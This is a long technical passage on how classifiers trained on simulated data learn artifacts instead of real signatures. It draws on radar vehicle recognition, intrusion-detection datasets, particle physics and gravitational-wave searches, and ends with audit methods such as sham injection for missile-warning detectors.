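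In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen collected dozens of versions of the story about a neural network trained to detect tanks and found no original source. The versions differ on the decade, the country, whether the tanks were American or Soviet, and whether the network had learned clouds, shadows, the time of day or a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. Branwen concludes that the event probably never happened.

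The story probably began with a question from an audience member. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled that about half a century earlier he had attended a talk on a network that detected tanks in pictures, and had suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen thinks the talk concerned work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built a tank recognizer for the Army at Philco-Ford in the early 1960s. Their method first converted photographs into outlines, which removes overall brightness, so Fredkin's explanation was probably wrong. Kanal later wrote that the system worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which would explain why nobody published a correction.

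Branwen also argues that the story exaggerates the danger. Modern developers usually start from a network already trained on a large, varied set of photographs, and they randomly shift, crop and brighten the training images. Both practices make it hard for a network to rely on brightness alone. Branwen adds that networks usually keep some of their accuracy on data from a new source.

MSTAR supports only part of that argument. Pretraining on photographs did not prevent the shortcut in Li and colleagues' network, which had a 50% clutter share. But the failure is less complete than in the story. According to Shaya, Geng and colleagues found that accuracy fell to between 50% and 60% when they swapped the clutter in the test images, still at least five times better than guessing. MSTAR is the better example for missile warning because other researchers can download the images and repeat the tests.

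### When the background changes

A newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, contains about 97,000 images of 40 civilian vehicle models in five kinds of scene. Its creators criticized MSTAR for using a single grass field. Shaya found the same background shortcut in the new dataset. When training and test images came from the same scenes, a network given only the background reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing. A control network given only the position of the square that blanked out the vehicle reached 5.2%, so vehicle placement explains little of the background network's accuracy.

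Shaya then trained on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested on a factory, a city and woodland:

| What the network saw | New images from training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Removing the background raised accuracy on the new scenes by 8 percentage points. Only the vehicle's surroundings differed between the two inputs, so this is direct evidence that the background was causing the network to make errors.

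The experiment also shows how easy it is to overestimate the shortcut's effect. When the scenes changed, the network that saw whole images lost 74 points, but the one that saw only the square around the vehicle still lost 64, so most of the drop has causes that the experiment does not identify. Some of them may still involve the ground, since the square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle's bounding box was only 45, filling about a third of the visible area. Changing the ground also changes the echoes from the vehicle itself, because waves bounce between the two.

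Shaya tested SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 unlabeled SAR images. It matched the original network on whole images when the scenes stayed the same, but scored 4 to 6 points higher when given only the background. Pretraining on radar images might have been expected to make the network rely more on the vehicle. Shaya suggests that SARATR-X may have learned to represent terrain especially well, but did not test this explanation.

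### SAMPLE: simulated twins of measured images

The US Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment) in 2019 to study what happens when networks are trained on simulated images. It contains 1,345 pairs of images of ten vehicles, according to *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024). Each pair consists of a measured image and a simulated image of the same vehicle from the same angle. Some of the measured images come from the MSTAR dataset.

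Comparing the images in each pair can reveal the simulator's errors. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) reports that SAMPLE's simulated ground is a uniform rough surface, which differs noticeably from the measured ground in brightness and in speckle, the grainy pattern typical of radar images. Uniform ground should reveal little about the vehicle type, so a network trained only on the simulated images probably cannot learn MSTAR's clutter shortcut. It can still fail on measured images because their ground differs from the ground in its training images.

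In 2021, Inkawhich and colleagues trained networks only on SAMPLE's simulated images and tested them on its measured ones. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 63.8%. Adding random noise to the images and using dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, raised accuracy to 88.3%. Adding label smoothing, which trains the network to be less certain of its answers, raised it to 91.1%. The best combinations of several networks, with their predictions averaged, reached almost 95%.

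These scores suggested that simulation could nearly replace measurement, but Camus and colleagues argued in 2022 that SAMPLE had made the task too easy. Its creators used computer models of the exact vehicles in the measured images and adjusted the details using notes and photographs from the measurement campaign. The images covered only viewing directions from 10 to 80 degrees around the vehicle. The creators also shifted each measured image to line up with its matching simulated image, which nobody could do in real use because choosing the right match requires knowing what the vehicle is.

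### Training on less perfect simulations

Camus and colleagues built a harder test with MOCEM, a SAR simulator that Scalian DS develops for the French defense ministry. They downloaded one computer model for each of the ten MSTAR vehicles. The models contained the kinds of mistakes a developer would make about a foreign military's equipment. The model bulldozer's blade was raised, but the real one was on the ground. A truck was 40 centimeters too long, and a log on the back of the anti-aircraft vehicle had the radar properties of metal.

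They then used Inkawhich and colleagues' methods to train networks on the MOCEM images, and tested the networks on measured MSTAR images. In a second round, they also randomly shifted each training image by up to 5 pixels in each direction.

| Training method | SAMPLE | MOCEM | MOCEM with random shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.8% | 23.5% | 43.1% |
| Adversarial training | 76.8% | 27.2% | 54.5% |
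| Noise and dropout | 88.3% | 21.0% | 30.0% |
| Noise, dropout and label smoothing | 91.1% | 20.3% | 31.4% |

The method that worked best on SAMPLE did worse than ordinary training on MOCEM, so a developer who relied on SAMPLE results would have chosen a poor method for this task. Camus and colleagues also report that all the networks trained normally, with no sign during training that they would fail on measured images.

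The random shifts raised the accuracy of ordinary training by almost 20 points without changing the vehicles, which is the clearest evidence in this experiment that the networks relied on a simulator artifact. The networks had depended on each vehicle appearing at exactly the same place in the image, as it did in the simulated images but not in the measured ones. Ordinary training gave them no examples of vehicles anywhere else. Every vehicle type was centered in the same way, so position gave no clue to the label and the networks could not have used it as a shortcut.

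The rest of the gap is harder to explain because the two experiments differed in many ways. The simulator might have left out important physics, or the methods might have failed because the measured vehicles no longer matched the simulated ones. To test the second explanation, Camus and colleagues made SAMPLE slightly more realistic by undoing the alignment of the measured images and adding unsimulated variants of two vehicles. In later papers, they report that accuracy fell from almost 95% to 66%, although the training images still came from the original simulator.

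They also showed that the MOCEM images contained more useful information than the first results suggested. Their own method, which combines adversarial training with domain randomization, reached 75% accuracy on measured images. Adversarial training alters each image slightly in the way that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the altered image. Domain randomization varies the simulation conditions, here including noise, ground clutter, resolution and vehicle position.

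### Where the scores stand now

Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, isolated the effect of the simulator by using the same vehicle models, materials and training method with two simulators. MOCEM searches the vehicle's surface for shapes that produce strong echoes, such as flat plates and corners, and calculates each echo with a formula. Salsa traces many rays as they bounce off the vehicle and adds up the results. Networks trained on MOCEM images classified 80.6% of the measured images correctly, and those trained on Salsa images classified 86.4% correctly.

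The vehicle models cannot explain that difference of almost 6 points. Both simulators also approximate radio waves in similar ways, so even fairly small simulator design choices can affect a classifier. The experiment does not show whether the MOCEM networks learned patterns that only MOCEM produces, or whether MOCEM left out details of the real signature that Salsa included.

Training on both simulators gave 87.9%, or about 50 more of the 3,203 test images correct than training on Salsa alone. This improvement is consistent with each simulator correcting some of the other's errors, but also with the two sharing most of their errors.

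The 2025 paper also reports a specific artifact of the kind described earlier for infrared targets. The simulation used for the 2022 images did not account for where within a pixel each reflection fell. Camus and colleagues computed the images on a finer grid and then reduced them to normal size, so that reflections could fall between pixel centers, as they do in a real image. This raised the accuracy of the MOCEM networks by about 4 points.

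A 2026 study by Camus and colleagues examined the ground beneath the vehicle. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground, and a perfectly smooth simulated surface makes these echoes unrealistically strong in certain directions. The researchers simulated each image with 30 different ground surfaces and trained separate networks on the different versions. Failing to account for this variation could lower accuracy by more than 4 points. Training on all 648,000 images together gave 87% accuracy, about the same as combining the two simulators.

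Such experiments have only recently become practical because simulation is now much faster. In 2022, simulating the training set with MOCEM took two weeks on two ordinary computers. Salsa can produce 21,600 images in less than 10 minutes on one graphics card.

The best networks trained only on simulation therefore misclassify about one measured image in eight, while networks trained on measured images misclassify about one in a hundred. The clutter shortcut explains little of this gap, since Shaya's network scored 98.5% without most of the background. But networks trained on MSTAR images also have the advantage of being trained on the same vehicles they are tested on. Some of the remaining errors are between similar vehicles. The combined 2025 model misclassified 20.4% of the images of one Soviet tank, the T72, as another, the T62, which is similar in shape and size.

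A team that has worked on the same test images for years could unintentionally adapt its methods to them. To address this, Camus and colleagues report similar results from a blind trial with other vehicles and another radar, in which the people who simulated the data and trained the models never saw the test images. They give no figures for that trial, but a missile warning developer would need this kind of test.

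Methods designed to ignore clutter do not always succeed. *IRASNet* (2024) measured how much each image region influenced several networks. Networks trained with two earlier methods still relied on clutter, although one method was meant to make them robust to it and the other tried to remove it from their internal features. The paper's own network, also called IRASNet, relied on clutter much less.

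### When only some types have realistic data

The SAMPLE and MOCEM experiments used simulated images of every vehicle type for training and measured images for testing, so a network could not learn to identify a vehicle type by recognizing that an image was simulated. A missile model might learn to identify missile types this way, because newer types will probably depend more on simulation than familiar ones.

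In another experiment on ATRNet-STAR, Shaya tested what can happen when the vehicle types have unequal data. All the images were measured, but Shaya varied the angle at which the radar looked down. The network had to recognize vehicles at 60 degrees. The training set included images at both 15 and 60 degrees for 30 of the 40 types, but only at 15 degrees for the other ten. Every type had the same number of training images, and Shaya rotated the types so that each was in the group of ten once.

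The network correctly classified 68.6% of the images of the 30 types it had seen at 60 degrees, but only 9.0% of the images of the other 10. A large change of angle makes recognition difficult, but accuracy was higher, at 22.4%, when none of the 40 types had training images at 60 degrees. Adding 60-degree images of some types therefore made the network worse at recognizing the rest. It assigned 89.5% of the images of the missing types to one of the 30 types it had seen at that angle, compared with 75% for random guessing, probably because it had learned to associate the appearance of a 60-degree image with those 30 types.

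The effect was larger when the training and testing angles were further apart. In tests at 45 degrees, accuracy on the missing types fell from 41.0% to 28.7% with training at 15 degrees, but only from 71.0% to 68.6% with training at 30 degrees.

The same thing could happen with simulated and measured data in place of the two angles. A missile classifier trained on real recordings of five familiar types and simulations of five new types could learn to associate real sensor noise with the familiar types. It would then tend to misidentify a new missile as a familiar one when the new missile appeared in real sensor data. Its results on the familiar types would not reveal this problem. Shaya did not test simulated images, so the size of this effect is unknown, but the angle experiment suggests it would be larger for a less realistic simulator.

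As a precaution, Shaya proposes that the system pass a radar image to an analyst if a possible vehicle type has no training images near that angle, which the radar's operator always knows. A missile warning system could similarly record which types it had learned only from simulation, and treat a confident identification of any other type with caution.

### Missile and infrared models

The missile classifiers and trackers described earlier have no comparable results on measured data. Resch and Sinn tested their networks only on more simulated data, and the hypersonic trajectory predictor also learned from simulated flights. Rialland and colleagues checked simulated exhaust plumes against measured ones but did not test a classifier.

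The infrared vehicle detector trained on both real and game-engine images comes somewhat closer, but its results do not show how a detector trained only on synthetic images would perform.

Resch's score of 97% on simulated signatures is therefore comparable to the score a MOCEM network would get on new MOCEM images. Such a score can be a poor guide to performance on measured data. In the radar experiments, networks that had all trained normally scored from 20% to 54% on measured data, depending on the method and on whether the training images were shifted. These results can't be used to estimate how far a missile classifier's score would drop. A radar image of a vehicle contains many bright points that a simulator must place correctly, while a distant missile may provide only a short brightness curve. A simulator might reproduce that curve more accurately, but if part of it was wrong, the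 classifier would have less of the real signature left to use.

The radar networks also had an easier task than a missile detector, which must also recognize when no missile is present. Every test image showed one of ten vehicles, and the network only had to choose among them. None of the SAMPLE or MOCEM experiments included empty scenes, so their accuracy losses come from simulation error alone, not from a label-source confound.

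## Audits of simulated events in network security and physics

Network security researchers have studied the case that the radar experiments leave out, in which a detector must distinguish attacks from harmless activity, and the data for each come from different sources. An intrusion detection system is a program that monitors network traffic and reports attacks. Organizations seldom release real traffic because it contains private mail and passwords, so researchers have relied heavily on artificial traffic since the late 1990s. They published much of it, which let others search it for artifacts.

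### The DARPA intrusion data

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory evaluated intrusion detection systems for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The laboratory built a small network to represent an imaginary Air Force base, generated ordinary traffic such as mail and web requests, and launched attacks on a few of the machines. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, reports that eight sites took part in 1999. They received three weeks of training data and two weeks of test data, with more than 200 instances of 58 attack types. The laboratory ranked systems by the share of attacks they detected with no more than 10 false alarms a day. The best four detected between 40% and 55%.

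In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh criticized the design of the evaluations, mainly the 1998 one. The laboratory said its background traffic was similar to traffic on real bases but published little evidence for this beyond word statistics for the email. Nobody had shown that a detection system would raise false alarms as often on the artificial traffic as on real traffic. Real networks also carry malformed but harmless packets from faulty software, which specialists call "crud", and McHugh found no sign that the laboratory had included any.

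The traffic volume was also suspiciously low. McHugh estimated a few tens of kilobits per second for a base with hundreds of workstations, while one university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500 kilobits per second. In the 1998 test scenario, 45 attacks targeted one machine and 28 targeted another, so a developer could have reduced false alarms by ignoring most of the network. McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing this or measure any effect on the results.

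Mahoney and Chan (2003) reported in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* that one of their own detectors had caught many attacks through the time-to-live value, a counter in every internet packet. The sending computer sets the counter to a standard number, commonly 64, 128 or 255, and each router along the way subtracts one, so that lost packets eventually expire. In the DARPA data, the attack packets had values one lower than those of the background packets. Mahoney and Chan believed that the laboratory had produced the attacks and background traffic on different physical machines, even when the packets carried the same sender's address.

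To find out how much such traces revealed, they built a detector that "could not possibly work". It read a single byte of each packet that opened a connection to the base. It recorded which of the 256 possible values occurred during an attack-free week, then raised an alarm at any new value. The version that read the third byte of the sender's address detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms over the two test weeks, which would have competed with the best systems in the original evaluation. The version that read the time-to-live value detected 24 attacks with four false alarms.

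Mahoney and Chan then compared the simulated background with traffic from a university server and found that the simulation was far too regular:

| Property of incoming traffic | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Different sender addresses | 29 | 24,924 |
| Different time-to-live values | 9 | 177 |
| Different TCP window sizes (how much data a computer will accept at once) | 7 | 523 |
| Different browser and program names in web requests | 5 | 807 |

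The real sample had about four times as many connections, but that cannot explain the gap in addresses. Half of the simulated addresses appeared in the first 0.1% of the traffic, while the real server kept receiving new ones throughout. An unfamiliar address usually meant an attack in the simulation, but unfamiliar addresses routinely connect to a real public server.

These detectors trained only on attack-free traffic, but the label-source confound still affected their scores because they learned regularities in the background traffic that the attacks broke. A missile detector trained only on real quiet scenes to flag anything unusual could have the same problem. In a test with simulated missiles, it could flag the missiles simply because they were simulated.

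### What happened when real traffic was mixed in

Mahoney and Chan combined each hour of the DARPA training and test data with an hour of traffic from the university server, shifting the timestamps so that both appeared to happen at the same time. The one-byte detector that had caught 79 attacks caught none in the combined data. The time-to-live version caught five, with 43 false alarms.

They also tested more serious detectors and judged whether the clue behind each detection made sense for that attack. A strange sender address is a plausible clue when the attack forges addresses, but not when it targets a public web server. The table shows results for four of these detectors, each allowed 100 false alarms.

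| Detector | Plausible detections, simulated traffic | Plausible detections, mixed traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PHAD | 31 of 51 | 19 of 23 |
| ALAD | 16 of 47 | 10 of 12 |
| LERAD | 49 of 87 | 25 of 30 |
| NETAD | 61 of 128 | 27 of 41 |

Across the four, implausible detections fell from 156 to 25. Plausible detections also fell, from 157 to 81, presumably because real traffic contains many harmless oddities that use up the false-alarm allowance. So even a developer who discounted every implausible detection in the simulated test would have expected about twice as many plausible ones as there were in the mixed traffic.

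Mahoney and Chan describe their criteria for plausibility as somewhat subjective, and they collected their real traffic from one server. Because all of that traffic was addressed to the server, the destination address still distinguished real packets from simulated ones after mixing. They had to modify several detectors that would otherwise have treated the two separately. Anyone who injects simulated missiles into real recordings needs to check for similar features that distinguish simulated from real data.

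### The time-to-live shortcut returns

Later datasets had the same flaw. The Australian Centre for Cyber Security created UNSW-NB15, which describes each connection by a few dozen measurements. *Feature Analysis for Machine Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection* (2021) found that a single measurement based on time-to-live detected attacks nearly as well as all 38 together, but could not plausibly explain why. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, 2026), which used a newer version of the dataset, attributes this to the harmless traffic and the attacks coming from different machines.

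Atif and Ali removed suspicious measurements in stages. At each stage they tested a classifier on held-out traffic from the same network and on traffic from a network that a Canadian institute built. They scored it with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier finds most attacks and most of its alarms are correct.

| Measurements removed | F1 on the same network | F1 on the other network | Attacks missed on the other network |
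|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-live | 0.997 | 0.049 | 96.6% |
| Time-to-live and packet lengths | 0.997 | 0.028 | 98.5% |
| Those, plus connection flags and window sizes | 0.997 | 0.812 | 12.9% |

The held-out score barely changed, while performance on the other network improved from useless to fairly good. Deleting the best-known artifact did not fix the classifier, and also deleting the packet lengths made it slightly worse. Atif and Ali conclude that many measurements carried traces of the source. A missile warning developer who removed one artifact could likewise see no change in the held-out score and little improvement on real data.

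The final score of 0.812 is probably too high, because Atif and Ali chose which measurements to drop by looking at results on the second network. The test had equal numbers of attacks and harmless connections, so the figures imply that the classifier still flagged about 27% of the harmless ones. The two networks also had almost entirely different types of attack, which may explain some of the failures.

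### Decision trees that reveal shortcuts

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, examined the trained models themselves with a program called Trustee, which builds a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions about the input) to imitate a model's answers. Trustee trains a tree on a sample of those answers, adds the examples on which the tree disagreed with the model, and repeats. After many rounds, it keeps a tree that agrees closely with the model and cuts it down to the few branches that handle the most examples. A network expert can then check whether the remaining questions make sense.

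One neural network sorted traffic into ordinary connections and VPN connections, which run through an encrypted tunnel, with published precision and recall of at least 99.9%. A decision tree with three questions, each about one byte, reproduced all of the network's decisions on the test data. The recordings of ordinary traffic began with an Ethernet header, which carries the machines' hardware addresses. About 90% of the VPN recordings had no such header, so the data that followed was in a different position. Byte 49 contained a protocol number in most VPN files and part of a hardware address in the others. This is a real case of the problem illustrated earlier with brightness values stored to a different number of decimal places.

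Jacobs and colleagues then altered those three bytes in the VPN files to resemble ordinary traffic. Accuracy did not change, because the network could use other bytes instead. The network's F1 score fell from 0.955 to 0.734 when they altered the first 64 of 784 bytes, and to 0.398, roughly what guessing would give, when they altered the first 128. The tree had matched the network on every test file but had not shown everything the network could use. An engineer who extracts a rule from a missile classifier would also need to alter the suspected cue, and to expect the classifier to use other cues in its place.

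Another model detected Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into sending back part of its memory. The model had a perfect score on held-out examples, although the test portion contained as few as three. The people who recorded the attacks had always left the connection open between messages, which gave the traffic unusual timing. The researchers generated 1,000 new attacks with the same tool, changing only that habit by closing the connection after each theft, and the model detected none of them. A comparable change for a missile detector would be a salvo fired at a different interval from the one in every simulated scenario.

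The size of an attack can also be a convention. Kitsune, a system that learns normal traffic and reports departures from it, detected an infection by the Mirai malware mainly from the number of packets. When Jacobs and colleagues spaced the attack packets further apart, Kitsune's anomaly scores fell into the range of harmless traffic.

The test closest to deploying a missile model used a classifier that read the individual bits of each packet. It scored 0.999 on CIC-IDS-2017, a dataset in which the attacks came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside. The classifier could again distinguish the two by the time-to-live field. It still scored 0.990 when retrained without that field and other prominent ones, leaving only a set of optional header bits. On traffic from a university campus, the original classifier averaged 0.282. It detected 14% of port scans, in which an attacker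 probes a machine for open services, and none of the attempts to overload a server.

Another detection program produced the campus labels, so some were probably wrong, but labeling errors are unlikely to explain such a large drop. Jacobs and colleagues could audit only models with public code and data, so their cases do not show how common such shortcuts are. Most missile warning models could not be audited this way because their code and data are not public.

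### Newer datasets with the same flaws

Flood (2025), in *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, uses the term "bad data design smells" for signs of poor dataset construction, such as highly repetitive traffic. In Flood's case studies, artifacts reduced classification accuracy by more than 90%. Flood partly remedied this by writing expert knowledge as formal rules and training models to obey them, which improved accuracy on other datasets by more than 35%.

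*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) audited a dataset of 3.6 million connections involving internet-connected devices. Excluding one category of attack, 99.5% of the attack connections came from a single machine. The dataset's creators recorded harmless background traffic first and each type of attack on later days, so the date alone was a strong clue to whether a connection was an attack and, if so, which type.

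Roy and Minu kept whole recording sessions out of training, which is stricter than holding out random connections. Random selection raised the detection rate for some attacks by up to 14 percentage points because connections from the same session appeared in both training and test data. But even under the stricter test, a model could use dates to recognize attacks, since the held-out sessions of each attack came from the same days as the training sessions. A model based on decision trees scored 92.6% using only the behavior of each connection and 99.3% when it also received timestamps. A missile developer who held out entire simulated scenarios could be misled in the same way if every scenario came from the same version of the simulator.

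Timestamps made no difference to a linear model, which cannot easily pick out several separate periods, and a neural network did worse with them. Removing the machines' addresses lowered the tree model's score only slightly, from 88.4% to 88.1%. When Roy and Minu also removed port numbers and software details, its score rose to 92.6%, but scores varied so much between the three random splits that this rise is uncertain.

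In one stealthy attack, infected devices contact their controller through ordinary address lookups. The detection rate for this attack was 27.8% with contextual information and zero with behavior alone. The behavioral measurements apparently contained no usable signature of the attack, so a developer would need to improve the measurements rather than the classifier.

These audits are easier in network security than in missile warning. Many of the network artifacts were in named fields, such as a date or an address, which an auditor can delete or rewrite. In an infrared scene, the artifact may be a slight pattern across thousands of pixels. Real network attacks are also common, so researchers who doubt a simulated test can collect some or stage their own.

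### Rare decays in particle physics

Particle physicists searching for an unobserved decay can train a classifier on simulated decays and on real collisions that contain only background. This creates a label-source confound, because every signal example is simulated and every background example is real.

Physicists can check whether a classifier has learned simulator artifacts by using a control decay, a common decay that leaves tracks in the detector similar to those of the decay under study. They simulate the control decay, select real examples of it, and compare the classifier's output on the two groups. One way to measure the difference is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. For each possible output value, they calculate the share of each group that scores below it, and the distance is the largest gap between the two shares. It is 0 if the distributions match and 1 if every score in one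 group is below every score in the other.

The earlier worked example shows how sensitive this distance is. Suppose the control decay has the same real signature *s* as the decay of interest and the same artifact *a*, whose mean is +3 in simulation and −3 in real data. The classifier that uses *s* + 3*a* would have a distance of 0.996, while one that uses *s* alone would have a distance of zero.

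A classifier can exploit the artifact a little and still pass the test. If the limit were 0.1, it could add about 0.042 times *a* to its score. Its held-out error would fall from 15.9% to 13.0%, so it would rank higher on held-out score, but it would detect only 81% of real decays instead of 84%. A more flexible classifier could exploit the artifact more by using it for the decay of interest and ignoring it in events that resemble the control decay. The control decay therefore has to be similar enough to the decay of interest that a classifier cannot easily treat the two differently.

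Physicists often look for a new decay as a bump in a graph of the combined mass of the particles it produces. Simulated signal events all have nearly the same mass, so a classifier may learn to accept anything with that mass. Suppose 10,000 background events are spread evenly over ten mass ranges, and the classifier accepts 8% of them in the range around the signal's mass but 5% in the other nine. The graph will show 80 events in that range and 50 in each of the others. Random variation would usually be only about seven events, so the excess could look like a discovery even though the data contain no signal. Physicists therefore also check that the share of background a classifier accepts does not depend on mass.

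In missile detection, the closest equivalent to a control decay is an ordinary rocket launch, which engineers can both simulate and record. A single launch differs greatly from a salvo, so the match is looser than in physics, where the control decay and the decay being studied pass through the same detector and leave the same kinds of particle.

### Gravitational-wave injections

Gravitational-wave detectors measure tiny changes in the lengths of two perpendicular arms as a wave passes. Researchers can train a neural network to find these waves by calculating the signal from two merging black holes and injecting it into recorded detector noise. As with injected missiles, the examples with and without a signal then both contain real noise.

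Even when the noise is real, the choice of injected signals can introduce a scenario convention. If the merger always occurs at the same point in a segment of data, the network may learn to rely on that position. If most simulated black holes are heavy, the network may do poorly on the longer signals that light ones produce.

Gravitational-wave researchers have good ways to detect such problems, partly because several detectors observe the same waves. The two LIGO detectors in the United States are about 3,000 kilometers apart, so a wave traveling at the speed of light reaches them at most about 10 milliseconds apart. Researchers can shift one detector's recording by several seconds and search again. Any apparent match is then an accident, so they can count these matches to measure the false alarm rate on real noise.

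If each detector produced 100 false alerts a day at random times, a pair would fall within 10 milliseconds of each other about once every 430 days. Infrared satellites and radars also provide independent observations of a missile, but shifting their recordings in time would reveal only accidental matches, not a shortcut that made two trained models miss the same attack.

Operators can also push a gravitational-wave detector's mirrors to imitate a passing wave. The test signal then passes through the real instrument and its electronics, so it cannot contain artifacts from software that inserts signals into data files. Similarly, a real infrared sensor records the exhaust from a towed burner.

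Gravitational-wave detectors now regularly record real mergers, so researchers can run a new network on old recordings and see whether it finds the events that established searches found. Those events are a biased sample, since established searches are most likely to miss weak or unusual signals. But they are real examples of what the network is meant to detect, whereas test launches provide no real examples of a large missile attack.

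## How to test for artifact reliance before deployment

A developer who has no recording of a real attack can still test a finished detector by altering its inputs and checking whether its output changes. A detector that uses the missile's signature should stop reporting a missile when the developer removes that signature, and its output should stay the same when only the simulator artifacts change.

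### Telling simulated scenes from real ones

To look for traces of the simulator, the developer trains a separate classifier to tell simulated scenes from real sensor scenes, using only scenes without missiles so that the classifier can't succeed just by spotting one. If all the missile-free training data are real, the developer can generate simulated missile-free scenes by running the attack simulator with the missiles switched off.

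Statisticians use the same method to test whether two sets of data come from one population, as *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) explains. If the two sources were identical, the classifier would be right about half the time on new scenes. With 1,000 held-out scenes, half from each source, its accuracy would rarely exceed 54% by chance. With 100 scenes, the equivalent threshold is about 63%. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes that the method must set some data aside for testing and often misses real differences. An accuracy near 50% is therefore only weak evidence that the sources match, especially when there are few recordings.

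The test takes one ordinary training run, but a high accuracy can also be misleading. If the real recordings come from summer and the simulated scenes show winter, the classifier may only have learned the season. In Liu and He's control, the developer splits the real recordings by date or sensor and trains a classifier to tell the parts apart, to measure how much accuracy comes from ordinary variation.

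Ramos and colleagues' experiments showed that a network can recognize a trace without being misled by it, so the developer should also run the missile detector on both sets. If the detector reports missiles in 0.1% of the real quiet scenes and 5% of the simulated ones, something in the simulated scenes other than a missile is raising its score. Neither version of the test can reveal artifacts that appear only with a missile, such as an interpolated brightness curve.

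### Sham injection

Besides adding a simulated missile signature, injection software may resample the recording, convert its number format and save it again. A sham injection puts a recording through all of these steps with the signature's strength set to zero. If the detector reports missiles more often in the sham versions than in the untouched recordings, the processing itself is triggering alarms.

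The closest published match comes from research on edited photographs. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, studied detectors meant to recognize photographs in which an image generator has replaced one region, such as a person's nose. The editing software passes the whole photograph through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, which slightly alters even the pixels outside the edited region. The researchers made several versions of each photograph and measured how often one detector called them fake:

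| Version | Called fake |
|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | 1% |
| Passed through the autoencoder, nothing edited | 91% |
| Ordinary edit | 89% |
| Ordinary edit, with the original content put back in the edited region | 88% |
| Ordinary edit, with the original pixels put back everywhere else | 11% |

The second row is a sham injection. The photographs in the last row still contain all of the generated content, but the detector misses most of them. Two commercial detectors also fell from over 90% accuracy to about 55%, where guessing gives 50%. A detector designed to be free of such biases fell from 97% to 81%. It fell to 56% when the edit covered at most a fifth of the picture, and a distant missile covers far less than a fifth.

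Restoring the original pixels leaves a seam around the edited region, which might have made the detectors miss fakes. Nebioglu and colleagues smoothed the seam, but detection stayed low. They also tested an editing program that never alters the background, and the detector flagged only 10% of the program's output as fake. Few of the detector's remaining alarms on restored photographs were wrong, so an operator who reviewed only the alarms would not have noticed the low detection rate.

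Sham injection needs only the injection software and recordings that the developer already has. It can miss artifact reliance if the software skips its resampling step when the injection strength is zero, because the sham file is then a copy of the original. The developer should check that, away from the missile, sham files differ from the originals in the same way that full injections do.

### A worked audit

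In a hypothetical example, an auditor makes a sham injection and a full injection from each of 1,000 recordings without missiles. The detector reports a missile in one of the untouched recordings (0.1%), 380 of the sham injections (38%) and 970 of the full injections (97%).

The first two rates show that the injection process causes alarms. Both sets come from the same recordings and neither contains a missile, so only that process can explain the 379 extra alarms. Random variation in a rate of 38% would be about 1.5 percentage points, too little to account for the difference.

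Of the 1,000 recordings, 380 triggered an alarm in the sham version and 970 in the full version. These counts add up to 1,350, so at least 350 recordings must have triggered an alarm in both versions. Between 590 and 620 therefore triggered an alarm only when the missile was present.

It is tempting to conclude that the detector would report 59% of real missiles, since adding the missile raised the rate by 59 points. The audit doesn't support that figure, because it doesn't show how the detector combines the two cues. Even if real missiles looked exactly like the simulated ones, all of these results would be possible:

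| How the detector might work | Real missiles reported |
|---|---|
| Either the processing or the signature is enough alone | 95% |
| The two add up, and the missile's part is all signature | 18% |
| The two add up, and half of the missile's part comes from artifacts drawn with it | 2% |
| The signature counts only if traces of the processing are present | 0.1% |

In the first row, the model raises no alarm on 62% of recordings with the processing alone, and on 3% when the missile is added. If the two cues act independently, the signature fails to trigger an alarm in 3/62 of cases, or about 5%.

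For the second row, suppose the detector's score varies with a standard deviation of 1 and averages zero on untouched recordings. A false alarm rate of 0.1% puts the threshold at 3.09. The sham rate of 38% means the processing adds 2.78 to the average score, and the rate of 97% means the missile adds another 2.19. Real missiles come without the processing, so their average score is only 2.19, and the detector reports 18% of them. Halving the missile's contribution gives the third row.

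The auditor can narrow this down by copying Nebioglu and colleagues' last step. After a full injection, the auditor restores the original pixels everywhere except in the small patch around the missile. Unless traces inside the patch affect the result, the detector should then report about 95%, 18%, 18% or 0.1% of the missiles for the four cases in the table, in order. This distinguishes all the cases except the middle two, which differ only in how the software draws the missile.

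Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a "spurious score" that puts the sham result on a common scale. To compute it, testers add the suspected artifact to inputs that the model had put in other classes and measure the share that switch to the suspect class. The researchers labeled models above 0.85 as relying on an artifact and models below 0.1 as normal. The invented detector scores 0.38. They used those limits to pick clear cases for an experiment, and a missile warning developer would probably want a much lower limit, because 38% of processed recordings is a lot of false alarms.

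### Removing or swapping the target

The developer can remove the missile from a simulated attack by rendering the scene again without it, or from a real launch recording by filling the missile's pixels from a frame taken before ignition. If the detector still reports a missile, it is using the rest of the scene. The MSTAR clutter tests on radar images worked this way.

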